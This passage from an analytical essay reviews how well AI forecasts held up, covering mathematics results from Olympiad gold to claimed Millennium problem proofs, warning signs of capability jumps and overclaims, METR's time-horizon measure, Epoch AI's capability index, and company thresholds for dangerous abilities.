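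Some outside forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

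In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of their scenario, and they call it "very unexpected". This surprise was in the opposite direction from the earlier one, which is possible because the earlier comparison concerned test scores and similar figures, while this one concerns how much AI speeds up research.

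How far ahead people looked affected their accuracy most on tasks they thought were very hard. The researchers of 2016 were about right on average about milestones they expected within ten years, but their dates for mathematics were decades too late. Forecasts made years ahead can still be accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years one by one. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits it with anticipating that models would write notes to themselves as they worked and then become agents, and with roughly predicting how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. It is one essay, and people remember it because it did well, so it doesn't show how often such detailed predictions succeed.

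Nardo adds that Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Similarly, the respondents to the 2025 survey came close on most of the benchmarks but expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times the actual level of public concern.

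## Mathematics: from competition problems to famous open ones

Some forecasts of slow AI progress rest on an argument instead of a trend. The argument is that a task needs real insight, which present methods can't produce, so they can't do the task. Mathematics is a good place to test this argument, because people regard great proofs as works of insight and can check whether a proof is correct. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose.

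The argument is often weakest in its claim that the task needs insight. Nobody knows what it takes to solve an unsolved problem, and the solution may just be long or use unfashionable methods.

### The Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for some of the world's best high-school students, who write full proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the problems. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the programs then ran for two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

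In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini completely solved five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, a result the Olympiad's graders certified. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the students' time limit, exploring several approaches in parallel. Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. OpenAI did not enter, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested a model on the same problems under the same rules, without the internet or other tools. That model also scored 35, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes was the minimum score for a gold medal.

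In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. People with more recent evidence did better but were still unsure. The Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% a week before the results. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff* had tested 11 leading models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest, and reported "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs. This described the test results fairly, but it was out of date within four months.

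Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people learned little about new abilities from the medal. The coach of the American team rates problems by difficulty, with 50 meaning "brutal". The five solved problems were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and one of DeepMind's 2024 programs had solved one rated 40. But reliability had improved, since each model could submit only one answer per problem and made no logical errors in five of them.

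The easiest problem involved covering a triangle of dots with straight lines. A person can see that with four or more lines, one must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, so only the three-line case needs analyzing. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. The hardest problem was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid while leaving one square bare in every row and column. The obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best takes 2,112, but no language model found the right number.

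The models had solved the problems that didn't need much insight and failed at the one that did, so someone who believed that models lacked insight could have gone on believing it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says the results still shocked mathematicians, and that some who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began experimenting with it.

### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

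That September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI was less careful in October. Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He was relying on a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, tracks Erdős's problems. Bloom replied that he lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and colleagues explained that the model had searched the literature.

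Finding those papers was useful, because old solutions can be hard to recognize when they use different terms. But it was weak evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new. Asking Bloom before the announcement would have prevented the mistake, which he corrected publicly within days.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the episode was still hurting OpenAI's credibility in May 2026, when the company announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. This time, outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

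The conjecture concerns *n* points on a flat surface and asks how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number was

n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In other words, the average number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* explains that the model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. This is tiny, since *n* must grow about 3 × 10^21 times larger before n^0.014 doubles, but any fixed power is enough to refute Erdős.

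Bloom, who also reviewed this proof, points out in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that most people who had worked on the conjecture believed it and were trying to prove it. The model instead looked for a counterexample by extending known techniques, with what he calls "superhuman levels of patience". Quanta Magazine reports a similar case, in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had wrongly ruled out.

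A publicly available model may already have been capable of the Erdős result. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce it. By then, though, the conjecture was already known to be false, and knowing that is a large hint.

Results were more modest on fixed sets of research problems. In February 2026 mathematicians gave AI systems and their users a week to solve ten problems in a challenge called First Proof. Howlett (2026) concluded in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". In a second round, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One AI solution used a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious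 to carry out.

By August, OpenAI's next model, Astra, had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 each. One of the problems concerned a question in quantum computing that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that this batch "hits home" in a way that earlier announcements had not, because he knew from his own work how much the problems mattered.

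### What experts expected of the Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had put the chance of AI solving another, or substantially helping to solve one, at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) adds a median forecast of 20% by 2030 and reports the reasons 277 experts gave between August 18 and September 15 of that year.

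These figures are close to an estimate based on history alone. If people solve one Millennium problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from September 2025, that gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. These percentages include solutions found with or without AI, but for the first two dates the median expert gave about the same odds that AI would solve one.

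The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Their written reasons differed too:

| Subject | Reasons for a high forecast | Reasons for a low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by leaders | In January 2025 DeepMind's chief executive said it was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes | In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from saying anything serious about them |
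| Test results | Olympiad gold and FrontierMath scores showed rapid progress | Olympiad problems yield to known techniques in an afternoon |
| The problems themselves | Proofs are checkable, and some of the problems suit numerical exploration | They require new concepts and deep creativity |
| History | AI changes the rate of solutions | People had solved only one in 25 years |
| Methods | Better language models would be enough, with Lean and human partners | AI would need an entirely new architecture |

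Many forecasters who gave low estimates also mentioned that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible.

Metaculus users were no bolder about the hardest problems. In November 2025, they gave a 38% probability on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). They expected the next problem to be solved, by humans or AI, in 2031, and the Riemann hypothesis in 2059.

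### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The first of the problems fell to AI on September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with its density set to 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (or friction) and *f* an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The prize question is whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time.

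OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. This establishes two of the four statements that the Clay Institute accepts as a solution. It doesn't settle whether the same can happen without an outside force.

OpenAI began the work on September 1, after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of AI agents, running on a new model still in training, to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then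 moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

OpenAI's agents relied heavily on the work of Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, two mathematicians in Madrid. Most researchers had been looking for such breakdowns with computer simulations, but Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had developed a method that used no computers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade whose speed becomes infinite. But the force needed to drive the cascade was no longer smooth, an obstacle that the agents got past. Charles Fefferman, who wrote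 the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

Two other people, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were close behind. They had worked on related problems for most of a year using several companies' models, and they were the source of the rumor. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts they had typed into OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. Such data could have contained useful ideas but could hardly have contained the answer, because the pair had only an unverified proof of an easier version.

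### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to a number *x*. Ignoring a slowly growing factor, the estimate is off by at most about x^θ, where θ depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis puts the zeros that matter on a single line, which makes θ equal to 1/2. For *x* = 10^20, the error would then be around 10^10. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* only requires θ to be some fixed number below 1. If θ were 0.9, the error could be around 10^18.

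Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on August 10, 2026, reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". This was defensible as a statement about mathematics, because showing that more of the zeros lie on the line need not lead to a proof for all of them, but it was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come.

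On October 6, OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this proof needed none. The article quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

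Six weeks later, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a broader version of it. In his note, excerpted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he traces the work to another result in OpenAI's October release. The proof adapts an argument the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the problem. Alpöge says he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a toy case, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He singles out Claude's suggestion of a very long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his note is the main evidence of who contributed what.

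Metaculus users had moved their forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into the 2040s by July 2026, and to 2035 by the week before the proof. Mowshowitz warns that many of them don't update old forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Claude also missed it, answering 0.05% when asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. After the announcement, prediction market traders went from a 5% chance to over 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

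The Riemann result is also better evidence than Navier–Stokes about what AI can do. OpenAI had tried every open Millennium problem and solved only Navier–Stokes, so a skeptic could say that problem happened to suit machines. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out.

### Grading the reasons

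The claim that these problems needed new concepts failed in a different way each time. It was false for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Navier–Stokes did need a new idea, but two people had already published it. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, Alpöge says that some of the ideas were new, and if his account is right, Claude provided part of the insight. Forecasters who gave low estimates could not have known any of this in 2025, but they could have recognized that they didn't know. Hofstadter had made the same mistake when he assumed that great chess required general intelligence.

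One expert on the panel wrote that existing AI could get new results only when they would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". That was reasonable in the summer of 2025, but it was a mistake to treat it as a forecast for 2030. The point about Olympiad problems was also true, but AI went from solving contest problems to solving a famous open problem in 14 months.

The argument from history was sensible for human mathematicians, but it had little bearing on a system that can put 10,000 agents on a problem for four days. The objection about the two-year wait concerned when a prize could be awarded, not ability. It may yet prove correct on a strict reading of the question, since the Clay Institute could not award a prize for OpenAI's proof before September 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

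The prediction that AI would need a new architecture is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not explained how its internal model works. Some forecasters had expected AI would need to combine neural networks with formal logic. In the Navier–Stokes work, the agents had their proof before another model translated it into Lean, so formal logic seems to have been used to check the proof rather than to find it.

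Forecasters who gave high probabilities were sometimes right by luck. Those who trusted DeepMind's chief executive picked the right problem and nearly the right date, since he had spoken of a year or a year and a half. But another company solved it, and did so with a written argument instead of the numerical exploration that some of them had in mind. Others relied on the Olympiad medal, which, if Epoch AI is right, revealed little new about ability. The best reason for a high forecast was that proofs can be checked. Lean let independent mathematicians confirm the Riemann proof in a day, when a proof of that importance would normally take them months. Even so, most of these forecasters expected the proof too late. The most optimistic quarter of the panel's forecasts for 2030 started at 50%.

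The panel's question also required a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI. Whether the Navier–Stokes result meets that requirement is arguable, because several mathematicians were already close to it. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine.

### Does a proof count if nobody understands it?

Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof itself, but no full-length paper. According to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

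De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want a proof to let people see why a statement is true, share the ideas and build on them. A proof should also give people a reason to believe the statement without having to trust somebody else. By that standard, a file that only a computer can follow falls short, even if it is correct.

Philosophers and mathematicians raised this objection in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, so it was not invented to deny AI credit. Some people who use AI share the concern. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologized that one of their own papers was "AI slop".

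This objection does not affect how the forecasts should be judged, because they were about whether AI would solve these problems, not whether people would enjoy the solutions. The low forecasters had predicted that AI would find no proof, and none of them had predicted an unreadable one. Relying on Lean also does not mean taking one person's word. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that wrong proofs of the hypothesis appear every year. This one passed several independent checking programs, and people also confirmed that the code states the actual hypothesis rather than an easier one.

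Understanding may also come after the proof. Within two weeks of OpenAI's October release, number theorists had worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and begun to derive its consequences. The full proof is far longer, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously, "likely immediately".

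## Which warning signs would have worked

People can find warning signs for almost any event after it has happened. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, looks easy to foresee in hindsight because two partial results had appeared in the months before it. A fair test of a warning sign therefore checks whether people could have seen it at the time, whether it would have appeared before real jumps, and how often it would have appeared when no jump followed.

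False alarms are easy to forget, and they matter most when jumps are rare. In a made-up example, AI systems lack 100 abilities today, and 10 of these will arrive as jumps within a year. A warning sign appears for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 17 alarms, or 47%, are correct, so an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true.

That is still far better than choosing abilities at random, which would be right 10% of the time. The sign's flags would be right more often where jumps are common. Researchers who sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, called 67 of 210 emergent. With the same error rates, the sign would correctly flag about 54 of those and wrongly flag about 14 of the rest, so 79% of its flags would be right.

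The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. Catching eight jumps is well worth nine wasted afternoons of extra testing, but nine mistaken announcements of a breakthrough would do real damage.

### Signs of a coming or overlooked jump

Trend lines worked best in games. A line through five chess ratings ending in 1988 pointed to a computer champion in late 1999, two and a half years after Deep Blue's win, and a line through Go programs' ratings was about two years late. Forecasters had years of data for both games, but only a few months of data for the MATH benchmark in 2021. In the ImageNet contest, AlexNet improved on the previous best score by more than four times the previous year's gain. Trend lines can also raise false alarms when people use a theory to justify a steeper line, as Deep Thought's developers did when they thought their next machine might beat Kasparov by 1992.

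Rare successes can reveal an ability before ordinary tests do. Forecasts from smaller models have relied on successes as rare as one in tens of thousands of attempts. This method works only if a program can check the answers and lucky guesses are unlikely. A cruder version pools results across many models. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had been solved by at least one model, while the best single score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Nobody has measured how many rare successes stay rare, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

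A large gap between a model's scores on two prompts suggests that the worse prompt understates what the model can do. On the MultiArith word problems, the original GPT-3 scored 8% with plain examples and 44% with worked ones. But the gap on StrategyQA, from 13% to 55%, came almost entirely from the format of the answers. A tester can catch that kind of false alarm by checking whether the worse score is far below chance, since guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right. The absence of a gap is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. No wording helped GPT-3 much when it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but PaLM later beat chance on that task.

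Hobbyists showed GPT-3 solving problems step by step in July 2020, 18 months before the paper that convinced most researchers. People also post many impressive screenshots that don't reflect a real advance, so this sign must often give false alarms. But a report is easy to check. A researcher could have chosen one prompt wording, tried it unchanged on 100 new problems and given the model no help as it worked. With a true success rate of 44%, the sampling error would have been about 5 points, small enough to distinguish the result from 8%.

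Partial results came in quick succession before the Riemann proof, with gaps of about eight and six weeks. The same happened before AlphaGo, when a network that could predict expert moves appeared less than a year before AlphaGo beat a professional. But this sign was misleading in the 1950s, when the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver appeared close together and Simon concluded that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Those programs worked on small problems that suited them, while the 2026 results all concerned the zeros of the zeta function and its close relatives. That difference might distinguish reliable signs from false ones, but such a rule is easy to invent once the outcomes are known.

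In the table, "yes" means people could have seen the sign beforehand, "no" means it was absent or too weak to help, and a dash means the sign does not apply or nobody collected the data.

| Case | Trend | Rare successes | Prompt swings | Hobbyist reports | Run of partial results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | yes | – | – | – | no |
| AlexNet, 2012 | no | – | – | – | yes |
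| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | yes, but late | – | – | – | yes |
| GPT-3 learns from examples, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | – | no |
| GPT-3 reasons in steps, 2020 | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | no | – | – | – | yes |
| Simon's chess prediction for 1967 | – | – | – | – | false alarm |
| Deep Thought's successor to win by 1992 | false alarm | – | – | – | – |
| StrategyQA, 2022 | – | – | false alarm | – | – |

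### Signs of an overclaim

Checking a trivial baseline would have stopped some overclaims almost immediately. BERT scored 77% at choosing the assumption behind an argument, but it scored 71% without seeing the argument. A literature search would have shown that the ten Erdős problems GPT-5 had supposedly solved already had published solutions. A high baseline score discredits the test, but it doesn't show what the system can do. For example, ELIZA outscored GPT-4o in a 2025 Turing test, even though GPT-4o could write working programs.

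Small changes to a task expose shortcuts. BERT failed completely on sentence pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, and Microsoft's translation system lost to the human translators once judges read whole articles. But almost any system will fail if someone searches long enough for a change that breaks it. An amateur could beat the Go program KataGo with a ring attack, although KataGo remained far stronger than people who played normally. Testers can guard against this by reporting how many changes they tried and giving people the same altered task.

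Fresh questions have the best record of the three. They exposed the weakness of Microsoft's claim, since the system did worse on sentences originally written in Chinese. They would have exposed the 1954 translation program if a visitor had tested it on sentences from a newspaper. They have also confirmed real ability, as when the best models of 2024 did about as well on new school arithmetic problems as on the published ones.

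| Claim | Trivial baseline | Small change | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA understands its users, 1966 | – | yes | yes |
| Human parity in translation, 2018 | – | yes | yes |
| BERT can follow arguments, 2019 | yes | yes | – |
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems, 2025 | yes | – | – |
| *Sound:* AlexNet's method works on photographs, 2012 | – | – | no |
| *Sound:* the best models can do school arithmetic, 2024 | – | – | no |
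| *Sound:* KataGo is stronger than people in normal play, 2022 | – | false alarm | – |
| *Sound:* GPT-4o has abilities that ELIZA lacks, 2025 | false alarm | – | – |

Poor results on fresh questions are evidence about the models tested, and they go out of date quickly. Eleven models did badly on new Olympiad-style proofs in March 2025, but two others reached gold-medal standard that July.

Neither table can give a real false-alarm rate, because the cases in them are ones people remember for being dramatic. Calculating that rate would require a list of candidate abilities drawn up in advance and a record of which warning signs appeared for each. The closest thing to such a record is the set of measures that research groups now update every few models.

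### METR's task-length measure

METR, whose 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, also maintains the best-known trend line in the field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people first do a set of tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

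p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours will succeed 80% of the time at two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

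| Model | When METR's estimate appeared | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the tasks, re-estimated 14 models, and found a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023, a factor of 7 a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, which would mean a factor of 10 a year.

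The models have repeatedly become too capable for the tasks to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because it had few tasks that long and had only estimated the human time for some of them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore applies to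 work that a program can check. Even for that work, the people METR timed were new to the task, as a freelancer would be.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks to the calculation. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

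Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does, so calling one model a big leap and another a small step has no fixed meaning. A bend in a trend line may therefore come from the scale used to measure AI rather than from a change in how fast AI is improving.

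### Whether the line gave warning

In 2025 the trend line predicted progress better than an argument for a sudden leap did. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had been reasonable to expect very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by reward). GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run rate of every 210 days, but there had been no very large jump.

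Since then the trend line has been too low. Extending it from GPT-5 to November 2026 gives a time horizon of about 11 hours at the long-run rate and about 25 hours at the 2025 rate, but the measured horizon was about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

Forecasters who adjusted the trend upward still guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made on January 14. The trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she predicted 24, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast had been much too cautious. The year's leading model is now at about her 80th percentile.

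A larger group's year-end forecasts were met or nearly met while its survey was still open. The survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), opened on April 20. The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 and the public predicted 3. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

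The trend line is a useful warning sign for the general speed of progress. It usually pointed in the right direction and was less wrong than intuition, but in 2026 the warning came late.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids depending on one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks on a single scale. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a method that also serves to compare students who have taken different exams. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

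s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the same curve as in Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model needs to have taken only some of the tests, and a new benchmark can replace one that has become too easy.

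According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. Progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. These findings compare the two years after the change with the two years before it, so nobody could have made them when the change happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested how well several candidate curves predicted results they had not yet used, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

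METR's recent finding that Anthropic had sped up made some people think that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) offered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's models had doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so each company may have had the same one-time gain from reasoning models at a different date. If that is right, a second bend in the industry's trend could be a false alarm for runaway progress. The index alone can't show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same bend.

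A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores. A capability jump is a change in what people can use a system for, so the index may keep rising steadily through one.

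### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. It also describes a possible test, in which novices work through a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

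The frameworks do produce warnings. OpenAI raised three of its risk ratings in 2025, including one that most forecasters had not expected to rise. It is much harder to tell whether those warnings came before the danger, after it, or when there was none, because a company can't safely wait to find out.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in the fall of 2026, teams of experts used the model on demanding research exercises in biology. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.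 Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's second biological threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed but objected to the method, in which Anthropic gathers many numbers, all a little higher than last time, and then makes a judgment without saying which number would have changed the answer. He expects somebody will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He had already warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

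Past cases give him some support. Worked examples in the prompt made GPT-3 much better at word problems without any change to the model, so a test on the day of its release would have missed the improvement. One weak stage in a long task can also hide what a model is close to doing. If a model succeeds 95% of the time at four stages of a project and 5% of the time at a fifth that needs judgment, it will complete 4% of projects. If a better method raises the weak stage to 90%, it will complete 73%. A tester who scored only finished projects would see almost no success until the method appeared, but one who scored each stage would know that only one obstacle was left.

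That is a reason to report results by stage and to repeat the tests when methods improve. It doesn't show that the thresholds are useless. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach has mostly led to good decisions, though he rejects the company's judgment on a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### The companies' answer

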